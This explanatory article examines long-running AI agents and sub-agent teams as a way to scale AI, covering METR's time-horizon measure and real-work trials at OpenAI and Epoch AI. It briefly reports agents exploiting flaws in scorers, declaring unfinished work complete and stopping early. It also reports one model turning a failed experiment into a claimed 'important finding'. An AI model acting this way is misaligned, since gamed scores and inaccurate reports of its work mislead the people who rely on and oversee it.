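# Long-running AI agents and parallel sub-agents as a way to scale AI

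## What long-running agents and sub-agents are, and what a scaling axis is

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program or searching the web, and reads the result, until it judges the task finished. By 2026 developers were letting agents work on one goal for hours or days, and some ran hundreds or thousands of them in parallel on the same task. Both practices use more computation without changing the model. Some developers describe them as a new way to scale AI, alongside building larger models and training them for longer. Whether that is right depends on how much a longer run or an extra agent improves the results, how predictable the improvement is, and how much it costs.

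### The agent loop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains the loop to programmers with a small example. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts. The model requests a test run, and the software around it runs the tests and returns the output, which lists three failures. Next, the model reads the file and its tests. It then edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth round, the model requests no action and only reports the fix, which ends the loop. A bigger job can chain dozens of actions, and unless the user sets a limit, the loop continues until the model stops requesting them.

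Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and cost is usually measured in tokens. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Everything in an agent's run counts toward that limit, including the instructions, each action and result, and the full text of every file the agent has opened, so long runs fill the window. The common remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of the record with a summary so that the agent can continue. Summaries omit some details, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. It advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the software inserts with every request.

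The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the loop, supplies the tools, stores the files, and can cap the number of passes or the money spent. When the model stops, the harness can end the run, tell the model to continue, or open a fresh session on the same files. Two agents built on the same model but with different harnesses can therefore behave differently over a long run.

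Many harnesses also let an agent start other agents, called sub-agents. A sub-agent receives a message describing one part of the task, works through its own loop in its own context window, and sends back only a final response. The lead agent, which splits up the task and combines the results, adds that response to its record but not everything the sub-agent read. Several agents working on one goal at the same time form a team, with or without a lead.

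A verifier is a test, proof checker or grader that checks whether a result is right. In the auth.ts example, the tests were the verifier. A mathematical proof written in a formal language has an even stricter verifier, while a market analysis may have none beyond another model's opinion. A single agent can use a verifier to decide whether to keep working, and a developer can use one to pick the best of many attempts.

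Developers tried the loop before models could sustain it. In the spring of 2023 two programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to write its own list of tasks, put them in order and add new ones as it went. According to Fortune (2023), BabyAGI's creator, an investor named Yohei Nakajima, had been trying to build a company run entirely by GPT-4, and the original version did not execute its responses. These agents soon lost track of longer jobs. A Tom's Hardware reviewer who tried both found no practical use in which they did well. By the summer of 2025 Anthropic had a research product in which a lead agent sent several sub-agents to search at once. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a model with a similar ability in January 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* reports that the April version uses up to 300 sub-agents and over 4,000 actions per task. *Agent swarms and the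 new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes an experiment from the same year in which the coding company Cursor set a long-running team of agents to building a web browser from scratch.

### Three meanings of "long"

A report that an agent "did ten hours of work" can refer to the time a skilled person would need for the task, the elapsed time of the agent's run, or the amount of computing the agent did. These can differ by a factor of ten or more in the same run.

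The standard measure of task length is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a stated probability. Human time here measures a task's difficulty, but one of the researchers behind the measure complained that readers often take it for the time an agent can work alone (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them side by side in an hour. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone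 who remembers the earlier ones.

Clock time is often much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long the company's coding agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and about three months before, that threshold was under 25 minutes. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at that point, is compatible with these figures. It describes how hard a task the model can do half the time, while Anthropic's figures describe what people asked of the agent, with pauses for their approval and corrections.

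Steps and tokens measure an agent's work more directly than elapsed time does. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed laboratory, followed an agent for twelve hours as it tried to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves. The agent submitted 224 versions for grading, 27 of which raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100. Another agent could spend the same twelve hours mostly waiting for a program to finish. Elapsed time is an even poorer guide with sub-agents, because twenty of them working in parallel can use twenty hours of agent time in one hour.

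The time an agent is allowed also differs from the time it spends working. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 665 runs by seven models on research and engineering tasks with budgets of two to twelve hours. Two thirds of the runs ended because the agent chose to stop, at a median of 32% of the budget. Most of those agents said the work was complete, but often it was not, as comparable runs that were still going at that point gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline. An agent given twelve hours may therefore work for only about four, unless the harness prevents it from stopping early.

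### What makes something a scaling axis

A scaling axis is a quantity that developers can increase with a fairly predictable gain in what the system can do. Predictability is the harder requirement to meet, since extra effort of almost any kind helps sometimes. With a scaling axis, developers can estimate in advance how much the next doubling will improve the system.

The best-established axes are the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. As both grow, the model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. Two later axes are reinforcement learning and test-time compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a problem. Developers first increased it mainly by letting models reason longer before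 answering. Longer runs and more agents also use test-time compute, but much of it goes into acting, seeing what happens and acting again.

For longer runs, the strongest evidence of a predictable gain comes from *EdgeBench*. The ByteDance researchers gave five models 134 tasks, ranging from software and science to games, with twelve hours for each attempt. Averaged over all tasks, each model's best score so far followed the same curve:

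S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time elapsed, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight, so the first doubling of time added 6.7 points and the second added 4.1. Several other S-shaped curves fit almost equally well, so the exact formula deserves little weight. A forecasting test is more persuasive: curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the remaining hours with a typical error below one point for every model. However, only the average scores were this regular. Progress on single tasks varied widely, from long plateaus to sudden jumps, so a developer cannot use the curve to predict progress on a particular task.

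*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from tests of somewhat older models on search, coding, reasoning and software tool use. When the researchers forced agents to continue to larger and larger text budgets, accuracy rose for a while and then levelled off or fell, in some cases without rising first. Agents lost answers they had found when working with less text. Running several attempts in parallel made it more likely that at least one was right, but the agents often failed to identify it.

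Verifiers explain part of this conflict. In *EdgeBench*, a hidden grader scored the agents' submissions and the best one counted, so a bad final hour could not lower the result. Li and colleagues' agents had to commit to an answer without a grader. On Zheng and colleagues' tasks, returning the last attempt instead of the best one lost about 8 points, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Longer runs look like a scaling axis when a reliable verifier scores the attempts, but much less so otherwise.

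The case for the number of agents as a scaling axis is less settled. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* presents "horizontal scaling" as the successor to ever larger models. But the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that extra agents mostly add speed, allowing a group to solve many problems sooner, and that adding more very quickly stops helping with harder problems. Experiments on how to divide a fixed budget among agents suggest that the grouping of the agents matters as well as their number.

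### Why longer runs and larger teams go together

Developers tend to use long-running agents and parallel sub-agents together. Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives reasons for this, one of which is that parallel work reduces waiting time. A single agent takes more than four days to do a hundred hours of work, while ten agents could in principle finish it in ten hours. This matters more as jobs get longer. The actual time saved depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Moonshot AI reports a speed-up of about 4.5 times from its system, which can use up to 300 sub-agents.

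The other reason to use sub-agents is memory. If one agent does five independent parts of a task in sequence, its context still holds the record of the first four when it starts the fifth, which takes up room and may mislead it. If five sub-agents do one part each, each context holds only the record of its own part. Together they can work through far more material than one context window holds, provided that their summaries contain what the lead agent needs. A single long run meets the same limit and handles it by compacting its context or passing its files to a fresh session. It therefore also spreads its work over several contexts, but in sequence rather than in parallel.

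Parallel sub-agents suit tasks that can be split into independent parts. Ho and Denain say nobody knows what share of tasks can be split this way, but they expect that most of the economically important ones can. METR's debugging example is hard to split because each step needs the full history of the steps before it.

### Four explanations for a gain

When a team of agents beats a single agent, it has usually also had more tokens, context windows and attempts. If the extra tokens produced the gain, a developer could give them to one agent and avoid having to coordinate several. If dividing the work produced it, larger teams might complete tasks that no single agent could, however much compute it used.

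The case for using more tokens starts with Anthropic's account of its own product. *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of finding obscure information online, and that multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. This is a correlation. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) offers stronger evidence by directly comparing agents that built whole programs with and without sub-agents. On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

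Extra tokens can improve results simply because a single agent would otherwise stop too early. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, a single agent stopped with 47% of the tests passing, while a team reached 77%. With a short added instruction to examine the original program thoroughly before writing its own, the single agent reached 75% at a fraction of the team's cost. A newer model passed 88% of the tests alone, and sub-agents added only 2 points.

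A rival explanation for the benefit of sub-agents is that each starts with an empty context, free of the dead ends that pile up in a long conversation. To test this without a team of agents, Lyu and colleagues passed a single agent's code through a chain of fresh sessions and compared it with one continued conversation. The fresh sessions improved faster at first on all three tasks, but showed a clear advantage at the end in only one case. The ByteDance team found that a context window of a million tokens beat one of 200,000 throughout a twelve-hour run, finishing 4.4 points ahead. A long record can therefore help, though this may depend on whether the agent is still learning from it or only reworking the same code. The two experiments also used different models and harnesses.

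Running more agents also means more independent tries, which raises the best result by luck alone. The standard way to use this is best-of-N, which runs N separate attempts and keeps the one that scores best. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run picked at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two scores 7.1 on average, and the best of all five scores 9, although no agent has improved. A long run also contains many attempts, so its gains could come from the same effect. To check this, the ByteDance researchers compared one continuous twelve-hour run with six separate two-hour runs on 17 tasks. The continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1, so on those tasks accumulated work added about seven points beyond the effect of repeated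 tries.

The word "team" suggests that gains come from real division of labour, but this is the hardest explanation to isolate. If agents do different parts of a job and the parts fit together, the team should still do better when the single agent gets equal tokens, fresh contexts and as many tries. Lyu and colleagues found some sign of this in long runs on hard tasks. Teams spread their code across more files and wrote shorter functions. On a program for displaying differences between files, the team finished clearly ahead at equal cost, and the single agent had put nearly everything in one file. Where the single agent had divided its own code into modules, the gap was small or the single agent did better. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only three tasks and no experiment varied the structure of the code alone. It also doesn't show whether the benefit came from having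 several workers or from the tidier plan that several workers require.

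## METR's time horizon, the standard measure of task length

Running an agent for longer helps only if the agent can keep a long task on course. METR's time horizon is the usual evidence that agents are getting better at this. It compares models without varying how long each one runs or how many agents share the work. A rising horizon therefore shows that newer models can handle longer tasks, but not how much a given model would gain from more time or more sub-agents.

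### Timing people and fitting a curve

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A one-minute task is to find a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a 56-minute task, the agent writes a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of about thirty. Every task has an automatic scorer.

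METR then timed skilled people on most of the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, but no prior knowledge of the task. Their attempts, over 800 in all, took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The average excludes failed attempts, even though only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. For the 21 tasks without human times, the researchers used their own estimates.

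Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. METR chooses and adjusts a harness for each model on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the pass mark is based on what people achieved.

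The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the runs. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

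To see how to read the curve, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. One-hour tasks are two doublings shorter than four hours, so the exponent is −1.2 and the predicted success rate is about 77%. On sixteen-hour tasks, which are two doublings longer, the rate is 23%. The success rate reaches 80% when tasks are 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. An agent described as able to do four-hour tasks is therefore dependable only on tasks of less than an hour, even if 80% success, a fairly weak standard, counts as dependable.

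The 50% figure also averages over large differences between tasks of similar length. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its estimate at the time of about two hours and 17 minutes for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Success therefore depended mostly on the task, and less on chance differences between runs.

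### Why success falls as tasks get longer

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99 to the 100th power, or 37%. It has even odds of completing 69 steps. Halving its error rate to 0.5% would raise its score on a test of single steps by only half a percentage point, but would double the length of task it has even odds of completing, to 138 steps.

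Sinha and colleagues named *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) after this effect. To study execution apart from knowledge and planning, they gave models the facts and the plan and had them carry out the steps. As summarized in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), early mistakes raised the error rate on later steps in models that answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, its accuracy at turn 100 stayed relatively stable. The simple calculation is therefore too optimistic for some models, because their chance of making an error grows during a run.

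In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposes an alternative to METR's curve based on the same idea. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success on a task of length t is then P(success) = 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, or the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

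Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For the invented agent this gives 77 minutes, compared with 48 on the logistic curve. The two models also disagree about very short and very long tasks:

| Invented agent, 50% horizon of 4 hours | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks | 77% | 84% |
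| Success on sixteen-hour tasks | 23% | 6% |
| 80% horizon | 48 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 1.2 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

Ord found that the half-life model fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others, with one fitted parameter instead of two. The 80% horizons give it mixed support. METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Later METR figures of about 55 and 20 minutes, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites, give a ratio of 0.36. Across all the models in the original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one, a bigger drop than Ord's model predicts. But METR cautions that its 80% horizons are not fully independent measurements, because they come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizons.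 An agent that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

The same data included people, whose success rate fell more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The pattern could also come from mixing people of different ability, because the strongest people account for most of the successes on the longest tasks.

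Mistakes compound much less if an agent can catch them. Suppose a reliable test follows each of the 100 steps and the agent may retry a failed step once. If the second try is independent of the first, the error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. GPT-5's results suggest that this estimate is too optimistic for many tasks, because an agent that fails in every run will probably fail on the retry too. But a verifier can still make an agent much more likely to finish a long run when its failures are occasional slips rather than gaps in ability.

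Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and saw signs of better recovery from errors. In 12 of 31 failed runs, OpenAI's GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while the company's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, twice as many as GPT-4. The two samples are not quite comparable, because o1 completed more tasks and its failures were on harder ones. Zheng and colleagues saw the same early stopping in 2026.

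### From a seven-month doubling to 3.6 months

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. When METR first published the chart in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest, at 59 minutes, and OpenAI's o3 soon reached about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Extending the line gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for a horizon of one working month (167 hours).

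There were already hints of faster growth, as o3 lay well above the long-run line. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused the oldest models' earlier scores instead of re-running them on the new tasks. The revision lowered the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

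Part of this speed-up came from the new choice of tasks. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, to 320 minutes. Lower results for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, but thinks they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It did not follow a strict rule when selecting tasks, so the growth rate depends on the tasks it chose as well as on the models.

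The best models were soon close to the limit of what the suite could measure. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In September, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information the company provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

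METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, if a working week is 40 hours, models would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, instead of in 2029 as the original trend line projected.

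The working week is not directly comparable with the earlier figures, which came from an older set of tasks. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the horizon to almost 70 hours by November. In March, Cotra guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like those in the old suite, if anyone could measure it. The new figure may be lower because the new tasks are harder for agents than old tasks that take humans as long, or because the February estimate was so uncertain. The trend within one set of tasks is more informative than a comparison between two sets.

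### How much the numbers can bear

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 29% of all the tasks in that suite as lacking a valid measured time. Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive because each attempt takes days and many fail.

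Longer tasks narrowed the margins of error. With the January revision, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But these intervals mostly reflect which tasks were in the suite and how the runs turned out, and they don't account for error in the human times.

On 29 November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), dropped that assumption and carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, as their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An agent with a measured horizon of ten hours could then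 have a true horizon between about four and 23 hours.

Both results follow from how METR draws the trend. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every model's true horizon is 2.3 times as long as reported, and the growth rate stays the same. At a doubling every four months, that error equals about five months of progress. The growth rate would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks. This could happen if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and that the public data are not enough to settle. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and correcting for this would make progress look faster.

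Other known biases affect the level. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter, because many of those who failed would presumably have needed more time. Accounting for these attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. In the other direction, METR believes its times are too long because the people it hired lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day. Kwa and colleagues measured this on problems from METR's own software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched the contractors' times. A task that counts as two hours might therefore take an experienced maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

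Horizon estimates also depend on statistical choices. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing one mistake in the fitting procedure cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that these tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This weakens the case that the rapid growth of 2023 and 2024 meant a steady gain in ability. It matters less for later growth, because the relationship is close to linear beyond 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential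 trend.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models of progress to the January data. All four match the past equally well, but their forecasts diverge strongly. This is a more serious problem for forecasting than the uncertainty in any single horizon, and adding longer tasks won't resolve it until newer models have attempted them.

### Realistic tasks and judgment

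The objection that METR's tasks are unlike real work is harder to answer with statistics. The tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are scored automatically. Most jobs involve other people, missing information and results that no program can grade. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of what knowledge workers do, a far broader claim than a horizon on software tasks can support. METR agrees that the horizon doesn't measure this, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

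To measure the effect of realism, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in their suite on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is reasonable evidence that, within the range the suite covers, messiness lowers agents' performance without slowing their improvement. But even the messier tasks had automatic scorers, so progress could still be slower on work without them.

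Supporters of the trend also point to other tests. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, though with very different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, but its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from public software projects, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days. They suspect that annotators underestimated the time needed for the easiest problems, which would make growth look faster than it was.

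The critic who wrote *Against the METR graph* replied on Transformer that such agreement proves little, because many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times, use similarly artificial tasks, and cover skills that AI companies train for heavily. The reply is convincing about real work. Benchmarks that share a weakness can all overstate what agents can do elsewhere, even if their agreement confirms that the trend is not peculiar to METR's choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also supports this view. The three measures on which it found faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Reinforcement learning depends on such checks to decide which attempts to reward.

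METR's November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble parts of research where success has no clear definition or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new direction to study. In such work, an agent can't correct its course by running a test after every step, and developers have little to reward in training.

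The models are getting better at some of this work. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas every model had scored "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. With so few judgment tasks, it is hard to predict how fast this ability will grow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses companies' records of their own work to argue that real horizons are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies.

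## How agents do on real work at OpenAI and Epoch AI

Naam's evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, which has studied how often its agents finish the work its researchers give them. These tasks arise from ongoing projects and depend on the company's own code and tools; they were not designed as tests. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a smaller trial on its staff's regular tasks and judged the results as it would judge an employee's work. In both cases, agents were much less reliable than one might expect from a time horizon of a working week.

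### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second report under the same main title on 18 November. For the September report, its analysts took real sessions in which research staff had used coding agents. Another agent classified whether each task succeeded. The analysts sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks. They left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, so the sample includes only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and excludes those that were hardest to judge.

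According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the November report used an updated method to compare March with October. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Better agents are only one possible reason for the rise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have learned which jobs to hand over. But if growing trust led them to delegate harder jobs of the same length, the figures would understate the improvement. Running old and new agents on the same tasks would separate these effects, but the published comparison doesn't do that.

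Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs a trained model for its users. By comparison, going from the shorter band of tasks to the longer one lowered October's success rate by 11 points. Some of the gap between kinds of work may come from length, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter. Monitoring may also be easier because an agent can look for familiar signs of trouble, while serving code has to be correct and fast inside a large existing system.

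Ord's half-life model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, also fits these results poorly. Under that model, 46% success at one task length implies 21% at twice that length, but OpenAI's agents achieved 35%. Many failures seem to have come from tasks the agents could not do regardless of length, rather than from mistakes that accumulated over long tasks. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on METR's tasks, consistently succeeding on some and consistently failing on others.

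OpenAI found that in the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The unaided success rate for tasks of that length was therefore less than half the rate with help included. A researcher who checks in occasionally can get much more from an agent than the unaided rate implies, but has to stay available.

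### More agents, and a less certain gain in research

OpenAI's researchers increasingly run several agents at once. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock. More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents, counting both the agents they started directly and sub-agents. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, though part of that increase may come from a shift to more expensive models.

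It is harder to tell how much research this activity produced. Grendel1209 (2026), a pseudonymous commentator on the November charts, points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that token use had risen about tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Agent activity can therefore grow tenfold without similar growth in the experiments that test new ideas. The extra agents may still have been useful, since experiments also need computing hardware and a better-chosen experiment can replace several poor ones. OpenAI had also restricted some training work after a security incident in July.

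The September report helps explain why. Research involves deciding what to study, then designing, building and running the work and analysing the results. A failure at any stage can hold up the rest. Agents had taken on more of every category of work since January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of their output. The stages that agents can't do well take up a growing share of researchers' effort as the others get faster.

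OpenAI's staff nevertheless value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. However, interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", or large amounts of low-quality output. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

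### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI's trial avoids one weakness of OpenAI's figures because it gave every model the same tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks from five categories of Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results with rubrics, which are lists of requirements for good work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

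In October, the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they did 65% of the job. For example, they could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

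In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A program can easily check that an experiment finished and produced a table of results, but someone with judgment has to notice that the table measures the wrong thing. Without that check, an agent that kept working for another ten hours could build on a false result.

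The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required them to infer a standard from examples. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart even after it was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style. But it had become good enough at a basic charting task that Epoch removed that task from the collection and partly automated it in daily work.

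Newer models did not change the overall result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's work, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. None met the standard for employees. This is strong evidence that a high benchmark score does not show that a model can work unsupervised. It is weaker evidence about jobs elsewhere, because Epoch is one small organisation that does a lot of research and writing.

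### Are real-work horizons tens of times shorter?

Naam compares company records with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. The predictions are METR-style horizons calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For the same models, the predicted horizon at 80% success was 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam also compared the real-work horizons with the predicted 80% horizon of the best models available on 1 September, which was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 177 times as long as the one at Google, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

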